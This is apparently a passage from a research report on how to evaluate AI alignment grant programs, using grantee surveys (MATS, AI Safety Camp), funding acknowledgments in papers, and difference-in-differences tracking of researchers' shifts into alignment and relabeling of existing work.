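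MATS also asked alumni about the stipend separately from the rest of the program. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without one. These answers are fairly believable, since fellows gain nothing by saying they would have worked for free. After similar answers to an earlier survey, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more fellows in winter 2023–24. Its staff recognized that the surveys missed people who found the stipend too low to take part. Still, MATS is a rare example of a program using self-reports to find out where its money made no difference.

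A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, and MATS (2026) analyzed 106 of them in a review of how it selects fellows. Alumni credited MATS with better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills were the most common single answer. MATS concluded that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, which is true if the last three answers are added together.

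A fellow whose résumé improved through MATS may get a job at a safety organization that would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The fellow can truthfully credit MATS with the job, but the field has no more researchers than before. Better skills are more likely to add to the field's research.

MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer its survey, and suggested treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. The results it published describe alumni's outcomes and the help they received, but don't estimate what they would have done without the program. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That figure doesn't show what they would have done otherwise either, and many of them wanted to do this work before they applied.

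### Checking the answers against careers

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Its organizers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 for a study. Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all the camps and separately looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Readers can therefore compare what participants said with what an outsider could see.

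In the tracking, they first looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published on it afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew from it. Then they removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. Those who remained had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
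| Survey: the camp was pivotal in starting alignment work | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Survey: the camp was a nudge, but they were already heading that way | 8 of 24 | 33.3% |
| Tracking: first AI or AI safety publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Tracking: plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey, counting everyone who didn't answer as unaffected | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

The share who called the camp pivotal is about twice the share with a plausible career change. Holton and Yagudin preferred the lower figure because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, and they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of future participants would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Their judgment is reasonable, but there is too little data to prove that the survey figure is too high. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 36 percent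 for the pivotal share, which is based on only 24 answers, and about 4 to 15 percent for the career-change share, so the two overlap. The two shares also cover different groups, because the survey included the earlier camps, which met in person.

The 1.6 percent is a useful lower limit if the four people were right about themselves. It rests on the very pessimistic assumption that the camp changed none of the 225 people who did not answer. A later passage in the study gives the number of pivotal answers as five, which would raise the limit to 2 percent. One of those five came from Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb. The study discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp, and Leech's answer may be accurate, but with so few answers, even one from inside the evaluating organization matters.

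The cost per new researcher depends heavily on the choice of measure. The organizers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the study assumed about 100 participants. At the study's rates of 5 to 10 percent, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. At 1.6 percent, the cost is roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

Tracking people afterward doesn't show what they would have done otherwise, either. Everyone at the camp was already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight people who seemed to change direction might have done so that year anyway. Counting publications also misses people who do useful engineering or write nothing under their own name. The drop from 21 people to 8 shows why an evaluator should look beyond a first publication, since most of the 21 already had relevant research experience. But Arb's researchers used their own judgment to choose those 8, without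 a comparison group.

The study was also designed to count conversions, meaning people who would not otherwise have joined the field, and it assumed that established researchers got nothing from the camp. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected in a comment that much of his own program's value lay in helping people become competent researchers sooner. The eight survey respondents who called the camp a nudge may likewise have started earlier because of it, but the study's 5 to 10 percent excludes them.

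A program can look far more influential when a question is worded one way rather than another. Of 20 people who answered a question about later applications, 14 had listed their camp work, but only two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety jobs. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed and was surprised by several clear cases, so the study gives some reason to think such programs bring in new people.

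### Why the answers may mislead

Grantees who hope for further support have a reason to overstate what the money changed. Kidd wrote that 63 percent of past MATS fellows had applied for funding to continue their research right after the program, as part of its extension. One respondent to the 2024 survey worried that having attended once might reduce their chance of attending again. Such fellows may need a reference or another place in the program, and MATS staff ran the survey. A researcher who hopes to renew a grant from a funder's small AI safety team is in a similar position.

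Gratitude can have a similar effect unintentionally. One alum told MATS that, apart from reading a well-known series of essays, the program had been the most significant event of their life. Someone who felt that way would probably not give a detached estimate of what they would have achieved without it. Pride may have the opposite effect, since some researchers prefer to believe they would have succeeded on their own.

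People also predict their own careers badly. MATS offers some fellows a four-month extension. In 2024 it asked fellows finishing the extension about their career plans, then followed up about five months later. Sixteen people answered the first survey and 18 took part in the follow-up. About half of the 16 rated their certainty about their plans at 7 or more out of 10, yet MATS found that few people were doing exactly what they had listed as their first or second choice. Many had hoped to join a leading AI company, but there was no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Three of the 18 were unemployed.

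A first choice is partly a hope, so these fellows may not have expected to succeed. Grantees may also be describing a hope when they say what they would have done without a grant. One of the winter 2023–24 fellows said they would probably have become a research engineer at an AI company, then added that this might not have been realistic. If grantees overestimate their other options, they will understate how much the grant mattered, so an evaluator can't just assume that self-reported effects are too high and cut them by a fixed amount.

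Low response rates make these problems worse, because an evaluator doesn't know whether the grantees who didn't reply resemble those who did. A grantee who left the field after a bad experience may ignore the email, and so may one who is busy running a successful lab.

### Better questions

Evaluators could ask for probabilities in place of words like "possibly". Suppose a funder asks ten grantees how likely they would have been to do the project without the grant. Four say 90 percent, four say 50 percent and two say 10 percent. The expected number of projects that would have gone ahead is

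(4 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.1) = 5.8,

so the grants added about 4.2 projects. With a yes-or-no question, the four people at 50 percent could go either way, and the count of additional projects could be anything from two to six.

If applicants give their forecasts before the funding decision, an evaluator can check those of the refused applicants, just as a funder could check its own. In the invented example, suppose that refused applicants who had said 50 percent went ahead 70 percent of the time, and that the other forecasts were accurate. Correcting the four grantees' answers in the same way gives 6.6 projects that would have gone ahead anyway and 3.4 that the grants added. This correction is far better than no check, but it may not carry over perfectly, since grantees usually have stronger proposals than refused applicants and may have better alternatives.

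Applicants will only answer honestly at that stage if their answers can't affect whether they get the grant. An outside evaluator could collect the forecasts and give the funder only totals, after the funder has made the awards. Arb offered some confidentiality by promising not to share participants' anecdotes without permission, but only about 10 percent of the camp's participants answered, against 46 percent for the survey that MATS ran itself, so using an outsider does not guarantee a good response. Funders such as the Alignment Project already require a final report, and they could require grantees to complete the evaluator's survey along with it, without ever seeing the individual answers.

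The questions should cover people's time as well as the project. A grantee might estimate how many months of the next two years they would have spent on alignment without the grant, and what else they would have worked on. Their answers would separate new work from accelerated work and show some of what the grant displaced. The same survey should include ARIA's question about other applications, because the evaluator can check the answer.

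Grantees can't report what they don't know, however the question is worded. They can't say whether a different team was about to start the same project, and they may not notice if their own project displaced other people's work. Among MATS mentors who answered a survey in winter 2023–24, 74 percent said that mentoring took time from projects they were pursuing outside the program. A fellow can honestly report that a paper would not exist without MATS and still not know that mentoring kept their mentor from writing another.

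## Linking papers to funders through acknowledgments

Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, often with a grant number. An evaluator can search these acknowledgments for a funder's name and count the papers, without relying on grantees' memories or the funder's opinion of its own grants. The search can also find papers published after a grantee's last report to the funder.

### From acknowledgments to a count

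The evaluator starts with a set of papers, such as everything a call's grantees have published since their awards, and looks for the text about funding, which isn't always in the acknowledgments. Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*, read thousands of British cancer papers by hand. In one, the acknowledgments thanked public funders, but a company's funding was disclosed in a separate statement. They also had to interpret the word "support", which authors use for money, equipment and encouragement. When the meaning was unclear, they assumed it wasn't money.

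The next step is to match names, since one funder can appear in full, as an abbreviation or in translation. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, found 7.4 million different funder names in Web of Science, a large commercial database of publications. Their software grouped nearly identical spellings and compared them with a list of known organizations. It looked for an exact match, then for one name inside another, then for a shared acronym. They checked an unmatched name by hand only if it occurred more than 1,000 times. Grant numbers can show which of a funder's programs paid, but authors often leave them out.

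The evaluator then has to divide the credit. If a paper names four funders, full counting credits each with one paper, so their totals add up to four papers when only one exists. Fractional counting credits each with a quarter, so the total is one. Full counts measure how many papers a funder had some part in, but only fractional counts can sensibly be added across funders. The equal quarters are arbitrary, though, because one of the four may have paid for nearly all of the work.

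An alignment paper can have several funders. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studied how much latitude people and AI models have when they judge which of two AI responses is better. The paper acknowledges ten grants or awards from six funders.

| Funder | Full counting | Equal split among funders | Split by number of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FWO (Research Foundation – Flanders) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
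| US National Science Foundation | 1 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| Flemish government | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| European Research Council | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Apple | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| UK Economic and Social Research Council | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding*, compared countries as funders by dividing credit for each paper among them according to their number of grants. This treats every grant as equal, which they called a major caveat, but no global dataset of grant amounts exists that would let them weight grants by size.

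It is also hard to tell which author received the money. Buyl and colleagues said who held the Apple fellowship, but such detail is unusual. *Getting to the bottom of research funding* (Aagaard, Mongeon and colleagues, 2021) examined food and renewable energy research from three European countries. Of the papers that acknowledged at least two sources of funding, 99.3 percent had more than one author, and the acknowledgments usually didn't connect the money to particular people.

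### How accurate the databases are

Grassano and colleagues compared their own reading of 7,510 papers with two databases. Web of Science identified 93 percent of the papers that acknowledged a funder, while PubMed, a free medical database, identified only 42 percent. But Web of Science had the wrong list of funders for 32 percent of the papers that it correctly identified as funded. It missed at least one funder in about a third of these cases and added at least one in the rest. In one paper, the authors stated that their study was not funded, then declared the organizations that had paid for their other work. Web of Science listed all of those organizations as funders of the study.

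Dalsgaard and colleagues ran a similar check on papers from all fields, using 250 papers for Web of Science and 100 for each of two other databases. Their Web of Science figures include name matching they did themselves.

| Database | Funders found | Listed funders that were correct | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 42% |
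| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 48% |

A funder that appears in one of these databases probably did support the paper, but the databases miss more than a quarter of funders. They probably miss small funders more often. Dalsgaard and colleagues failed to match 0.1 percent of the names that occurred at least 1,000 times, but about 74 percent of those that occurred fewer than ten times. Miao and colleagues discarded every name that occurred only once, about 3.1 million out of 3.8 million. That is reasonable for comparing China with the United States, but it could remove a small alignment fund from the data.

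Funding data is also incomplete. Web of Science consistently covered funding only for journal articles and reviews, according to *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016), but much alignment research appears at conferences or as preprints. Open sources have had larger gaps. *Leveraging the Global Research Infrastructure to Characterize the Impact* (2025) reported that, on average, fewer than 25 percent of journal articles had funder data in Crossref, a registry to which publishers send information about their papers. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found that OpenAlex had standard funder identifiers for 6 percent of its publications. OpenAlex planned to start extracting funders from the full text of papers in 2026, which should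 help.

An evaluator of one alignment call doesn't need to rely on these databases. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects, and a small team could read all of their papers.

Reading the papers can't recover funders that the authors left out, but complete omissions may be rare. In a study of cancer research papers, Grassano and colleagues emailed a sample of authors who had named no funder. From the replies, they estimated that fewer than 3 percent of all the papers in the study had outside funding but mentioned none of it. Fewer than 40 percent of the authors they emailed replied, however, and acknowledgment habits may differ in AI research.

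### Counting AI papers by funder

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgments to estimate how many AI papers companies had funded. Their data came from Scopus, another commercial database, and covered about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They collected 78,333 funder names from these papers and from others connected to them by citations. They reviewed the roughly 4,200 most common names by hand and judged 382 to be companies, or 216 after merging variants such as "Amazon" and "Amazon Research". Software then found 2,754 close matches to those 216 among the remaining names.

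Companies funded 4,801 of the papers (10 percent), and other organizations funded 25,190 (51 percent). The remaining 19,820 (40 percent) had no recorded funder. The companies' share rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022.

Gnewuch and colleagues described several sources of error. One person did all the manual classification and may have missed companies with little information online. The software accepted only names that were at least 90 percent similar, which reduced false matches but probably missed some real ones. Scopus contains errors, and authors sometimes forget to disclose funding. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, is absent because their version of Scopus didn't include it. Their figures are also inconsistent. They describe the 49,800 papers as dating from 1998 to 2022 in one place and from the last five years in another, and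 their counts for the ten conferences add up to 51,233. Most of these problems are too small to explain the rise in company funding up to 2020, but they might explain the two-point fall afterwards.

The study can't show what alignment calls achieved, because it doesn't separate alignment from other AI research and groups philanthropies with government agencies. The full list of funder names is public, so someone could search it for alignment funders, but the data end in 2022, before most of the large calls.

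A count of alignment papers by funder would be more useful, but is hard to find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divides 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability among the authors' institutions. That can't stand in for a count by funder, since a philanthropy, a company or the university itself may have paid for a university's paper. The Future of Life Institute does have a tally for a single funder, with 43 peer-reviewed papers from its own 2015 call, but it counts each paper in full, so any other funder of those papers could claim them too.

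### Why alignment papers are harder to match

Papers funded through the 2025 call for technical safety research may list the funder in their acknowledgments as either Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, its new name. An evaluator who searches for only one name will miss some of these papers. Searching from a list of funders' old and new names avoids this.

Papers are harder to link to funders when the money was regranted or pooled. A researcher paid through Manifund might thank Manifund, the regrantor who chose the project, or the donor who supplied the money. The Alignment Project pools money from many partners, and OpenAI gave about a fifth of it. If a paper acknowledges only the Alignment Project, an evaluator could reasonably credit OpenAI with a fifth of the paper. The evaluator could also credit OpenAI with the whole paper under full counting, or with none of it if only named funders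 receive credit.

Many alignment researchers receive computing power instead of cash. Buyl and colleagues thanked OpenAI for credits to use its GPT-4o model. OpenAI is not in the table above because Grassano and colleagues' rules exclude donations in kind. Including it would cut each funder's equal share from a sixth to a seventh. The Thinking Machines safety grants consist of credits, so under the same rules they would not count as funding for any paper.

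Some help with computing is even harder to trace. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, thanks a named individual for support with computing resources at the Center for AI Safety. Software that looks for funders could easily miss this, and Web of Science may not even store such an acknowledgment. *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (2016) describes a check of one journal's 2014 papers, in which 116 papers had acknowledgments but the database returned only 83. The missing ones didn't mention research funding.

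Researchers often don't mention unrestricted support to their organization in their papers. They may just list the organization as their employer. Grassano and colleagues found that authors rarely thanked their employers, and that they credited the Higher Education Funding Council, which gave universities general funding, in only about 0.4 percent of the cancer papers. To include such support, an evaluator would have to find out who was funding the organization at the time and decide how much of each paper to credit to them.

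Forum posts, which many MATS alumni publish, are another gap. They need not include a funding statement, and journal databases don't cover them.

Other researchers credit too many funders. Grassano and colleagues warned that authors may "strategically (or mistakenly)" name funders that did not support the paper. A researcher with a $1 million science agency grant and a $50,000 alignment grant might thank both in every paper, and splitting credit equally would then give the alignment funder half the credit for the whole laboratory's output. Aagaard and colleagues also describe authors who have two grants for very similar research and leave one out to hide the overlap. Evaluators most need complete acknowledgments for these projects, because substitute funding clearly existed, but these may be the projects with the least complete acknowledgments.

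Payroll records can avoid some of these problems. Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues (2018), in *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, rejected acknowledgments as "often either missing or overly vague" and instead used records from one American university to identify the students and postdoctoral researchers each grant had paid. They credited a paper to a grant if one of these people published it with the grant's lead researcher in the same year or the next two. Alignment funders could ask grantees for the same information. It would reveal some papers with no acknowledgment, but it wouldn't show the effect of computing credits or of a grant to someone working alone.

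### Money that was present but not needed

Even perfect records would show only that a funder's money supported the research behind a paper, not that the research depended on it. In *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) observed that most studies of particular funders had assumed the money was the main cause of the papers acknowledging it. They compared the quality scores of 113,877 British articles and found that funded research tended to score higher. They pointed out that this could be because the money improved the research or because stronger researchers won funding.

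Miao and colleagues tried to estimate, from acknowledgments alone, what would happen if the United States stopped funding research involving other countries. If this affected every paper that named an American funder, it would affect an average of 17.5 percent of other countries' papers in 2018. If it affected only papers with no funding from elsewhere, the figure would be about 8 percent. An alignment funder could make the same two calculations for its own papers. But the lower figure is not a true minimum, because some researchers with a single funder would have found another or done the work without a grant.

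In the earlier invented example, a funder paid for 40 projects, 24 of which would have happened without the call. If each project led to one paper that thanked the funder, a search would find all 40 papers. The acknowledgments in the papers from those 24 projects could be identical to those in the other 16.

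## Tracing who moved into alignment, and from which fields

Researchers' earlier papers give some indication of what they would have worked on without a grant, which acknowledgments can't show. An evaluator can track each grantee's *alignment share*, the fraction of their papers in a given period that are about alignment. If this share rises more after the grant than it does for similar researchers who never applied, the grant may have moved some of the grantee's effort into the field.

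No published study seems to have traced who moved into alignment after a specific funding call, and from which fields. Some researchers have counted AI safety papers without following the authors' careers, and others have followed authors through other parts of computer science. The AI Safety Camp study tracked participants' publications but had no comparison group. An evaluator would have to combine these methods.

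### Comparing grantees with similar researchers

Economists call the basic calculation difference-in-differences. The evaluator takes the change in the grantees' average share and subtracts the change in the comparison group's:

effect = (grantees after − grantees before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In an invented example, alignment makes up 10 percent of the grantees' papers in the three years before a call and 40 percent in the three years after it. Among similar researchers who did not apply, it goes from 10 percent to 25 percent. The estimate is

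(40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points.

Someone who looked only at the grantees would attribute 30 points to the grants. If there are 40 grantees, and papers are a fair guide to working time, that would mean 12 extra person-years of alignment research each year instead of 6.

Even 15 points is probably too many, so it is safer to treat it as a maximum. The calculation assumes that without the money, the grantees would have followed the same path as the comparison group. But the grantees had chosen to write an alignment proposal and the others hadn't, so some grantees were probably moving into the field already. Earlier papers can show whether the true figure is lower. Suppose that in the three years before those in the example, the share was 4 percent for the grantees and 8 percent for the comparison group. That would mean the grantees gained 6 points before the call, while the others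 gained 2. If the grantees would have kept gaining 4 points more than the others without the grants, the grants account for only about 11 points.

The comparison can also underestimate a call's effect. A prominent call may make alignment respectable in a small discipline and draw in people who never applied. Subtracting the comparison group's rise then removes part of the call's effect.

The comparison group should resemble the grantees in field, country, career stage, output and the share of their earlier work that was on alignment. Career stage and output matter because some researchers are much more likely to move than others. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied topic changes among 3.7 million computer scientists. The researchers most likely to move into AI had published more papers than about 82 percent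 of their peers. If the grantees are similarly prolific and the comparison group is a random sample of computer scientists, the estimate of the funding's effect will be too high. Rejected applicants may be a better comparison because they also wanted to move, but usually only the funder knows who they are.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each author or to each paper. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP) as they began to publish more at general machine-learning conferences. The share of their papers at NLP venues fell by roughly 9 percentage points when every author counted equally, but by only 1.4 points when every paper did, because the most prolific authors then dominate the average. For an alignment call, weighting authors equally shows how far the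 typical grantee moved, while weighting papers equally shows how much of the group's combined output moved.

Jurgens kept only people who were still publishing on NLP in the later period, which removed 1,222 of 5,403 authors. That suits a study of where active researchers publish, but an evaluator of grants should keep the people who left, because a grant can add to research by stopping someone from leaving.

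### Growth that a new call did not cause

The comparison group matters because alignment has been growing quickly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of that year's papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5 percent), 580 in 2024 (4.0 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

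The Alignment Project can't have caused any of this growth, since its first grants date from February 2026. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call came too late to cause the jump between 2023 and 2024. These figures show the trend that a new call's grantees were already part of, but not what the field would look like with no alignment funding, because earlier grants may well have contributed. For example, a researcher whose alignment share rose fourfold between 2023 and 2025 only matched the growth at these conferences.

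The trend also varies by country. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which counts AI safety articles under a broad definition, found that annual output grew between 2019 and 2024 by 66 percent in the United States, 119 percent in the United Kingdom, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India. The Alignment Project drew applications from 42 countries, so a mostly American comparison group could make its grantees look unusually quick to move into alignment.

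Growth also differs by topic. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how ideal agents reason and act, fell from 17.6 percent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025, though the number of papers rose from 6 to about 8. Because the topic has hardly grown at these conferences, a mathematician who starts working on it is better evidence that something particular, perhaps a grant, made the difference than someone who starts testing chatbots for weaknesses, as many others have.

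### Deciding which papers count

All these figures depend on what counts as a safety paper, and according to ETO, no authoritative definition exists. Most published counts cover safety, which is usually broader than alignment. Researchers have chosen which papers to count in three main ways.

One way to identify alignment papers is to search for keywords. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed irrelevant matches, leaving 6,442 papers. Roytburg and Miller also scored each author by the balance of safety and ethics terms in their papers. This score doesn't measure how much of a researcher's work is on alignment, because someone with one safety paper and fifty papers on databases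 would count as purely a safety author. Of the authors in the set, 78 percent had only one paper in it. To calculate the share of a researcher's work that is on alignment, an evaluator needs everything the researcher has published.

Another way is to start from known organizations and people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 safety labs and individual researchers, including preprints on their websites. This finds research that never reaches a conference, but it is a poor way to find newcomers, such as an economist who has just turned to alignment, because they won't be on existing lists.

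The third way is to train or instruct software to apply a definition. ETO's partner analysts labeled articles by hand, and ETO used the labels to develop a classifier. Silva and Oduro gave written definitions to a language model, which screened every paper. They then had a second version of the model reread the likely safety and ethics papers. To check the labels, they had another company's model repeat both stages on a sample. The two sets of labels matched on whether to keep a paper after screening for 98 percent of papers, but on whether safety or ethics was a main goal for only 85 percent.

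| Source | Method | Safety papers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Language models, narrow definition | 2,182 | 2020–2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | 2020–2025 |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Existing collection, labs and individuals | 1,780 | Up to July 2025 |
| ETO | Trained classifier, broad definition | About 45,000 | 2018–2023 |

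ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023 but was still only about 2 percent of AI research. It counts far more publications than the other three and defines safety research more broadly, including robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability and bias.

Two studies can look at the same papers and disagree about which ones count as safety research, because they define it differently. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 papers in the newer data that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety. Under Silva and Oduro's definition, only 27 percent of these counted as safety, while 31 percent were about reliability or explainability, 32 percent were general machine learning, and 10 percent were ethics.

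A disagreement of that size can determine whether a researcher appears to have moved into alignment. For example, someone might write six of every ten papers on the robustness of image recognition, win an alignment grant, and then write six of every ten on whether language models hide their goals. Their alignment share would stay at 60 percent under a broad definition that counts both topics, but rise from 0 to 60 percent under a narrow one that counts only the second. The narrow definition seems better for this purpose because the researcher's work has changed. An evaluator should choose it before seeing the results, and also report the estimate under a broad definition.

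Classification errors matter less if they affect everyone equally. If the software wrongly counts 3 percent of papers as alignment for both grantees and the comparison group, before and after the funding call, most of the error cancels when one group's change is subtracted from the other's. The error can remain if grantees start describing the same work in different words.

### Finding what the grantees gave up

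We can't tell from a rise in alignment share alone where the extra effort came from. If three hypothetical grantees each went from 10 percent to 40 percent, the extra effort could have come from a different source in each case.

| | Alignment papers | Other papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grantee before | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Ana after | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben after | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Chloe after | 2 | 3 | 5 |

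Ana has replaced three papers on other topics with three on alignment, which looks like redirected effort. Ben has added five alignment papers without giving up any other work, so he has probably hired people or found a way to work faster. Chloe has added only one alignment paper, and her total output has halved. She may be spending her time learning a new field, or she may have become head of her department. An evaluator who reported only each researcher's share of papers on alignment would count all three as equally successful.

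Ana's next step is to see which topics shrank, and that requires detailed labels. Jurgens first sorted papers by the subfields in OpenAlex, a free database of publications, which put about 74 percent of them under "Artificial Intelligence". By that measure, researchers who had moved away from NLP venues had changed topics no more than those who stayed. When Jurgens instead sorted the papers into 50 groups by the content of their titles and abstracts, the movers' topics had clearly changed more. If Ana had moved from computer vision to alignment, the broad labels would probably not have shown it.

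Knowing how far someone has moved is also useful. *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) separates how often scientists change topic from how far they move. Other researchers have measured that distance by, for example, the overlap between the works cited in old and new papers. The distinction would help an evaluator tell a robustness researcher who moved a short distance into alignment from an economist who moved much further.

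An evaluator would need to find out who wrote the extra papers from Ben's group. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, so the evaluator can check whether the first authors are new to the group. Author order is less helpful in mathematics and economics, where names are often listed alphabetically. New doctoral students have no earlier papers, so they have no "before" share and can't be included in the difference-in-differences estimate. Jurgens looked separately at each newcomer's first three first-author papers. An evaluator could do the same, comparing new students in grantees' groups with new students in similar groups.

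Public data on students is incomplete. Jurgens found usable publication records for the advisers of only 31 percent of 1,228 doctoral students. A funder could ask grantees whom they hired, and whether those people would otherwise have joined, say, a physics group or left research.

### Where safety researchers come from

The recent maps provide little information about authors' home fields, because they record where a paper appeared and not what its authors used to study. In Silva and Oduro's data, 97.1 percent of safety papers appeared at machine-learning and NLP conferences, but so did 97.5 percent of all papers, so the first figure is weak evidence that nearly all safety researchers come from those fields. The data would not include an alignment paper published in an economics journal.

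The best evidence on how researchers move between fields covers computer science as a whole. Lu and colleagues labeled each author as AI, systems or theory each year, according to where they published most. They counted 918,862 changes of label, 53.8 percent of them to AI. That is about 494,000 moves into AI, but many of the other 424,000 may have been researchers leaving AI, so the net gain could be as small as 70,000. Evaluators of an alignment call likewise need to count departures, since a field can attract many newcomers and still grow slowly.

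Yearly labels like these would also miss many of the moves that matter to an alignment funder. A theorist whose share of alignment papers rises from zero to 40 percent would still be labeled a theorist, and a machine-learning researcher who moves entirely into alignment would still be labeled an AI researcher.

### Following the Alignment Project's recruits

The Alignment Project is a good case to follow because it set out to recruit from other disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute says the programme's 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. The Institute had organized its research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, as questions for particular disciplines, and suggested that readers go straight to their own discipline.

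Outside recruits are easier to identify because they usually start with an alignment share near zero. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are economic theorists, and part of their project concerns "memory design", the choice of what an AI system should remember or forget. If they publish several papers on controlling AI while similar theorists continue to write about auctions, they have clearly shifted effort into alignment, and an evaluator can check which of their usual topics they wrote less about. It would be harder to show that the grant caused the shift, since their interest in AI may have come first.

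The method would reveal almost nothing about LawZero, another grantee. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit to develop AI that is safe by design, so its researchers' alignment share is presumably close to 100 percent with or without the grant. An evaluator would instead have to ask whether the grant let LawZero hire more people or finish its work sooner.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project falls between these cases. They are testing a new method for training AI models, and ETO's definition gives a new variant of gradient descent, the standard training method, as an example of research that ordinarily doesn't count as safety. A paper on the method's speed would probably not count, while one on steering models toward aligned behavior would. The share of their work counted as safety could therefore depend on how they divide their results between papers.

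A small team could collect the publications of all 60 project leaders by hand and record each leader's home field from papers written before the call opened in July 2025. The team should choose the comparison group now, before anyone knows the results. Some outsiders it picks may be among the more than 800 applicants, but the institute could check the names. The first useful estimate is probably at least two years away. The team should include working papers because economics journals can take years to publish.

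The call may still have too few grantees in each discipline to show which disciplines responded most. Suppose changes in researchers' alignment share have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points within each group. With 60 grantees and 60 comparison researchers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points, so the study could detect a 15-point effect. With 10 economists in each group, the margin is about 26 points, and adding more comparison economists would not bring it below about 19.

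## Telling new alignment work from existing work under a new name

The share of a researcher's papers that count as alignment can rise because their research changed or only because they describe it differently in their abstracts. Research on robustness, interpretability (how a model works internally) and uncertainty (how far to trust its answers) is older than the alignment label, and much of it may serve alignment well. A researcher can therefore honestly call the same paper alignment or leave the word out, and a funding call gives them a reason to include it. Open Philanthropy's staff worried about this relabeling in 2017.

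### What a new label can mean

Suppose a research group has spent ten years making image-recognition systems robust to unusual inputs, and then wins an alignment grant. It might continue the same experiments and falsely label them as alignment work, claiming without believing it that they will help keep AI under human control. Or it might continue the same experiments and correctly explain why a system that notices unusual inputs is easier to oversee. The new description would be fair, but the research would be the same. The group might also use its methods on a new problem, such as whether a language model behaves differently when it appears to be unobserved. In that case the research would have changed, even though much of the code and expertise would be old.

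Funders will mind a false label most, but even an accurate one adds no research if the old experiments would have gone ahead anyway. The only advantage of an accurate label is that alignment researchers may find and use results they would otherwise have missed.

Comparing papers can show that a group's research stayed the same, but not that the group would have done it without the grant. If its last grant was running out, the group may have needed new money to continue the same experiments, and the unchanged project would then be fully additional.

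### Why relabeling pays

Calls often favor applicants who already have a project under way. The UK AI Security Institute asked Alignment Project applicants for their five most relevant earlier outputs and judged teams partly on their track record. It wanted projects to start, ideally, within two weeks of signing the funding agreement, and recommended that they last 6 to 24 months. One person who sent in a question objected that the start date left no time to recruit researchers. A team that already has staff, code and early results can meet these terms much more easily than a team new to the subject.

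The institute also asked for originality beyond "incremental improvements to existing work", which should count against proposals that only continue an old project. But applicants can more easily present an old project as original when the reviewers come from another field.

Funders sometimes want researchers to describe existing work in a new way. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says it deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Many of the people best qualified in those areas had probably never called their research alignment. If one of them finds that an old line of work answers one of the institute's questions, they can legitimately say so in a proposal.

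### Relabeling in other sciences

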